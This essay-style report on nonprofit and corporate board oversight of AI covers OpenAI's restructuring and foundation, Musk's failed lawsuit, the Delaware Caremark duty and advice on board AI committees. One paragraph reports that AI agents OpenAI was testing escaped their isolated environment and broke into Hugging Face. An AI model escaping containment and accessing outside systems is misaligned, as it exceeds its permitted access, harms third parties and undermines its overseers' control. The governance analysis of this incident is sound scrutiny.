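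The lesson also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's defence of the deal. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argues that the company's success raises the value of the Foundation's shares and so lets it spend more on good causes, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. That is a real benefit, but an argument based only on financial return would apply equally to a charity that owned shares in an oil company. To satisfy Lesson Six, the board would also have to show how running the AI business serves the nonprofit's purpose.

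Lesson Seven's call for discipline is harder to meet because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Tufts Now asks how a board can oversee itself. The attorneys general required yearly training on the two sets of duties, but training cannot make directors independent reviewers of decisions they have already made for the company.

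### Musk's lawsuit and the record by late 2026

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and unwind the restructuring (Verfassungsblog, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). Musk had argued that any breach was incomplete, or unknown to him, until Microsoft invested in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company was created in 2019 (Daily Journal). Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026), but no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

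The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. That leaves enforcement largely to the attorneys general, who had agreed not to object to the restructuring but can still act if OpenAI breaks their conditions or the Foundation's directors neglect their duties.

The record so far is mixed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and met no pushback, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is the best evidence that the committee's power works in practice, although OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why.

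In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain sees this as a sign that OpenAI may not be following the mission-first rule. The incident alone does not prove this, because directors who think only of the mission can still be badly informed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures, and as of September there was no public evidence that it had its own staff.

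On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a vote on the PBC's board. That met the one-year deadline. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published around the deal's first anniversary, stresses that the other nine of the 11 directors it lists serve on both boards. OpenAI does not appear to have published its first yearly report on the mission by early December.

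A planned stock market listing adds to the pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill said that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

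### Too little protection, too much, or the wrong tool

Not For Private Gain argues that the deal protects the mission too little, calling it a "substantial improvement" on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable purpose. Its strongest evidence is that the nonprofit gave up full control of the business and the right to govern AGI. The charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it survives as a principle, but it does not legally bind the company because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

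Fried and Reiter are concerned instead with what a mission's guardians can cost investors. OpenAI's new structure illustrates this danger. The Foundation controls the board through a special class of share, separate from its 26% stake. As Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, it could therefore sell the whole stake and still choose the directors. It would then bear none of the financial cost of its decisions.

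But investors can learn about this power before they buy, and can pay less for the shares because of it. Other stockholders can also remove PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. In November 2023, the guardians gave way. On the evidence so far, commercial pressure on the mission looks like the bigger problem, though Fried and Reiter's concern would be much stronger if the Foundation blocked a major release for a year.

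Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, doubts that corporate governance is the right tool for catastrophic risk and looks to public regulation instead. The hypothetical vote shows why his view is persuasive. OpenAI's directors can delay their own model, but they cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar one the next day, and the hospitals at risk have no say in either company. Fiduciary law does not set a maximum level of danger for all companies.

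Regulation so far covers only part of the problem. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, a California AI safety law, if it violates the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain considers this framework weaker than OpenAI's older safety policy, partly because it mostly covers models released to the public. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The Foundation's committee has authority over safety practices in such testing, but the framework largely does not apply there.

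## How boards should oversee AI risk and use AI themselves

OpenAI's Foundation can halt a dangerous release only if its directors learn of the danger in time. Any board whose organisation builds or buys AI has a similar problem. Delaware law addresses it through the Caremark duty, on which Peregrine bases much of his advice about AI.

### The Caremark duty

The name comes from a 1996 ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and then monitor it. Stockholders who sue can argue that the directors set up no such system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings ("red flags").

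Either way, the stockholders must prove bad faith, which means showing that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even gross negligence is not enough. A failure of oversight is therefore a breach of loyalty rather than of care. The 1996 court called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

The claims became somewhat easier to bring after the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, Blue Bell received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 and executives knew of the problem. The complaint also said that the board's minutes for that year mentioned sanitation only once, to note that an outside audit "went well". The directors replied that the company had followed food safety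 regulations and that management regularly briefed them on operations. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold little but ice cream, so the board needed its own system for staying informed about it.

Blue Bell's directors went to trial in March 2026, in the first Caremark case to get that far. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a result in the directors' favour "highly probable", although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

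The duty also covers executives. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their areas. They must deal with red flags or report them upward, and are liable only if they act in bad faith. Five weeks later the court dismissed the suit against both officers and directors, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). The dismissal left the rule for officers in place.

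Charities have no stockholders to bring a Caremark suit, so the duty matters to their directors mainly as a standard that an attorney general might ask a court to apply.

### Lesson Four and the problem of the messenger

In Lesson Four of their CLS Blue Sky Blog article, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson apply the McDonald's ruling to AI. They see the OpenAI crisis as a reminder of the law's "likely expectations" of boards, and call for an internal system that requires the executive team to report AI safety concerns to the directors without waiting for the right question.

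The authors link the lesson to allegations that the board feared Altman was developing AI unsafely. WilmerHale later found that safety concerns had not prompted his dismissal. The board's complaint about the release of ChatGPT is a better example, because a reporting rule would have settled beforehand whether executives had to tell the directors about the release.

Lesson Four does not specify what executives should report, or how quickly. It also relies on the people the board is supposed to supervise. Fairhurst was responsible for harassment complaints and was also accused of harassment, and OpenAI's directors doubted what their chief executive told them. A board therefore needs at least one way to receive warnings that the chief executive cannot block. In other writings, Peregrine provides one by giving the organisation's senior lawyer and compliance officer their own roles in AI oversight.

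### Peregrine's advice from 2021 to 2026

Broccolo and Peregrine (2021), in *Fiduciary Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, urged the directors of health care organisations not to leave AI to management. They proposed a standing board committee with expert members to monitor how management carried out the AI strategy and report regularly to the full board. The chief legal officer would help determine which AI matters needed the board's attention and who was responsible for them.

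They also saw a shortage of staff with "AI literacy", by which they meant more than technical skill, and wanted directors and executives to receive continuing education. Their most useful point for patient safety is that an AI tool can change after a hospital starts using it, so the hospital has to keep checking that the tool is safe and effective as long as it is in use.

In an April client alert, Peregrine (2022) also warned that an AI failure could become a "mission-critical risk" under Caremark. He wanted the chief legal officer and the chief compliance officer to prepare together for regulation, and suggested that boards consider recruiting directors with AI experience.

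The advice became more practical in 2023. McDermott's *AI and the Next Frontier* (2023), an associate's summary of a webinar by Peregrine and his colleague Jennifer Geetter, recommends that companies begin with low-risk, high-reward uses, such as back-office support, so that staff can gain experience while the compliance team works out the rules. It also recommends extending AI literacy to the whole workforce and creating a company glossary of AI terms. The same year, Peregrine and David Jarrard, founder of Jarrard Inc., wrote in Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals could have both a board technology committee and an AI ethics panel within management.

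The division between board and management became Peregrine's main theme in October 2024, when the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*. The NACD wants boards to strengthen oversight, deepen insight and develop foresight. This means specifying which technology decisions must come to the board, keeping directors' knowledge up to date, and reserving agenda time for emerging technologies.

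In an article on the NACD report, Peregrine stressed that AI governance, by which he means management's internal policies and procedures, is no substitute for board oversight. In 2021 he and Broccolo had used the same phrase for the board's own framework. The distinction matters because executives who already have an AI governance programme may ask why the board needs to do anything more. He also expected researchers and developers to object that directors would slow innovation, and thought boards should listen to them.

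Peregrine developed the distinction between management's role and the board's in a two-part podcast, the American Health Law Association's *Health Care Corporate Governance* (2025). Management develops the AI strategy and runs the systems. The board oversees how management carries out the strategy, makes sure risk controls exist, and decides which AI investments and partnerships need its approval. Directors need enough proficiency to do this, and he would pay them, even at large charities, to attract people who have it. A board that cannot recruit an expert could hire one to advise its committee.

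Peregrine also wants boards to have "a seat at the table" when AI threatens large numbers of jobs. He admits that no law specifically requires this, and bases his view on the board's general responsibility for the workforce.

His position on committees has shifted. The 2023 webinar raised the possibility of a committee with delegated powers. In the December 2025 podcast, he supported a technology committee but hesitated to let it make decisions for the board. By April 2026, in another episode for the American Health Law Association, he doubted that every director could keep up with AI in the 300 to 350 hours a year that directors typically give to a board. He asked whether committees with delegated powers now made more sense. He feared that directors who could not keep up would resign or come to depend on management.

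This is a sensible response to how fast AI is changing, but if three directors understand AI and the other nine leave it to them, the board depends on those three instead of on management. The full board would still need regular reports that its non-experts can question.

Peregrine acknowledges that little supports any particular structure. He distrusts the term "best practice" because no process exists to confirm that a practice is the best, and he says of the NACD report, "It's the best we have." He offers no evidence that hospitals with AI committees harm fewer patients.

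### A warning about a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital system uses an AI tool to flag chest scans that may show lung cancer. The tool caught 92 of every 100 cancers when the hospital bought it, but catches only 84 after the hospital replaces its scanners. If the hospital sees 500 of these cancers a year, the tool will now miss 80 instead of 40.

Management's AI governance group should be the first to notice if the tool is missing cancers, by comparing its results with confirmed diagnoses every month. The group cannot wait for an alarm, because a tool that misses cancers produces fewer alerts, which can look like good news. Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor of corporate law at Boston University, writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a fall in alerts from automated monitoring may be as worrying as a rise.

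The group should have agreed on a limit beforehand, say 88 in 100, and must tell the chief medical officer the same day if the figure falls below it. The chief medical officer has radiologists read every scan without relying on the tool, then informs the chief legal officer and the chief compliance officer. Those two officers work out whether the hospital must notify patients or regulators, and can go to the board themselves if the chief medical officer downplays the problem.

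The board's technology committee should hear about the fall from 92 to 84 within days, not at its next quarterly meeting. In April 2026 Peregrine said that executives must take such warnings to the committee "right now" and explain what they mean. One page would be enough to report the fall, the number of patients affected, what management has done and what it still does not know, which may include the cause. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, a legal analysis of AI and Caremark, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out that AI systems often work as "black boxes", which makes it harder to establish what went wrong after an incident.

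The directors should ask how long the problem went unnoticed, whether other tools depend on the same scanners, and when management will report back. They should not try to repair the model themselves. The minutes should record the answers. If patients have suffered harm, or management wants to keep using the tool, the committee should take the matter to the full board.

At a hospital run like Blue Bell, executives would see the monthly figures, but the board would hear only that the supplier's annual audit had gone well.

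### What a court would enforce

Bongiorno and his co-authors, lawyers at WilmerHale, wrote on 14 May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI oversight, and none appears to have done so by early December. Peregrine had not seen such a case either when he recorded the 2025 podcast. The following April, he said governance lawyers "have long assumed" Caremark liability for AI.

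It is reasonable to assume that the ordinary standard applies to AI. Matera argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard, only the evidence directors need to show good faith, such as records of how they tested and reviewed a system. Nothing in *Marchand* limits its reasoning to food. But the ordinary standard is generous to directors who try, and it would be equally generous to those who try to oversee AI.

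A ruling of 13 August 2026 shows how generous that treatment is. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee, and management reported on safety risks at every board meeting. But in January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight, because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never replaced them. Stockholders argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags in management's reports.

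The Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the judge thought the stockholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) says a red flag also has to be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows.

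By that test, a newspaper article about AI errors in medicine would not be a red flag for the hospital's directors, but the fall from 92 to 84 probably would be. Directors who discussed the fall and chose a remedy that failed would almost certainly be safe, while those who read the report and did nothing for a year might not be. In February 2026 the same court refused to dismiss claims that certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

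A claim that the hospital had no reporting system at all would be harder to bring. If a patient safety committee already reported to the board, a court might well treat that as a reporting system, even if the committee had never discussed AI.

The enforceable duty is therefore much narrower than Peregrine's advice. Directors must make a real effort to have the most serious risks reported to them and respond to specific warnings. An AI committee, expert directors, literacy training and a cautious start with low-risk uses are good practice, but directors have wide discretion over such choices under *Marchand*. In the 2025 podcast, Peregrine warned that no liability insurance would protect directors who declared AI too complex and walked away. That is an extreme case, and a board that makes an honest effort faces little risk of liability under Caremark.

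The better reason to follow the advice is that it may prevent harm. But Boeing's reporting system, which protected its directors in court, did not prevent the door plug from blowing out. A hospital board that wants to protect patients should check results, such as the number of missed cancers, as well as whether the reports arrived.

### Directors' own use of AI

Peregrine is much less keen on AI as a tool for directors. In the second part of the 2025 podcast for the American Health Law Association, he called himself "a get off my lawn guy" on the subject. He had seen consultants promote AI for managing information, evaluating risk and taking minutes, but no evidence that it materially improved governance. In his experience it could overwhelm a board with data and options. He also saw "huge trust issues" in delegating directors' work to AI, though he did not rule out changing his mind.

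Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. It found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 45% had used it to prepare for discussions or to compare their company with others, and roughly 30% to summarise board papers. Yet 54% said their company gave directors no guidance on using AI, and only 6% reported a formal policy for the board.

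The survey's sample is small and excludes nonprofits, and its co-sponsor, the Diligent Institute, belongs to a company that sells software to boards. The survey also measured how many directors use AI, not whether their boards make better decisions, so it does not answer Peregrine's objection. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, report that most respondents to a separate survey of governance professionals were unsure whether their directors used AI tools at all.

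Confidentiality is the most immediate risk. Corporate Board Member points out that board papers are among a company's most sensitive documents. Of the directors surveyed, 49% had heard of board members using public or consumer AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case in which someone had put board materials into an unapproved tool. Directors may be using public tools only for general questions, or they may not know what their colleagues upload. Kira Ciccarelli of the Diligent Institute wants boards to define where AI is appropriate and "where confidentiality lines need to be drawn".

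Peregrine worries that AI cannot take minutes as a good board secretary does, because it misses the tone of a discussion and which points the directors emphasised. Board records matter in lawsuits. The Blue Bell stockholders built their case on what the minutes left out, and Boeing's directors benefited from a long record of reports. A word-for-word AI transcript could create the opposite problem by preserving every careless remark for a future plaintiff to use.

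The effect of AI on directors' independent judgment is harder to detect. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) urges boards to preserve directors' "informed judgment, healthy skepticism, and accountability" as they adopt AI tools. A director who reads only an AI summary of a long board book may miss the line reporting that a diagnostic tool now catches 84 cancers in 100.

Peregrine distrusts these tools, but his worry about directors' limited time is the best argument for them. A director with 300 hours a year for board work and a full-time job elsewhere will look for help, and an AI system that explains model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, may help that director ask management better questions. This use need not involve confidential papers, and it leaves the decision with the director. It is also the kind of low-risk start that the 2023 webinar recommended to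 companies.
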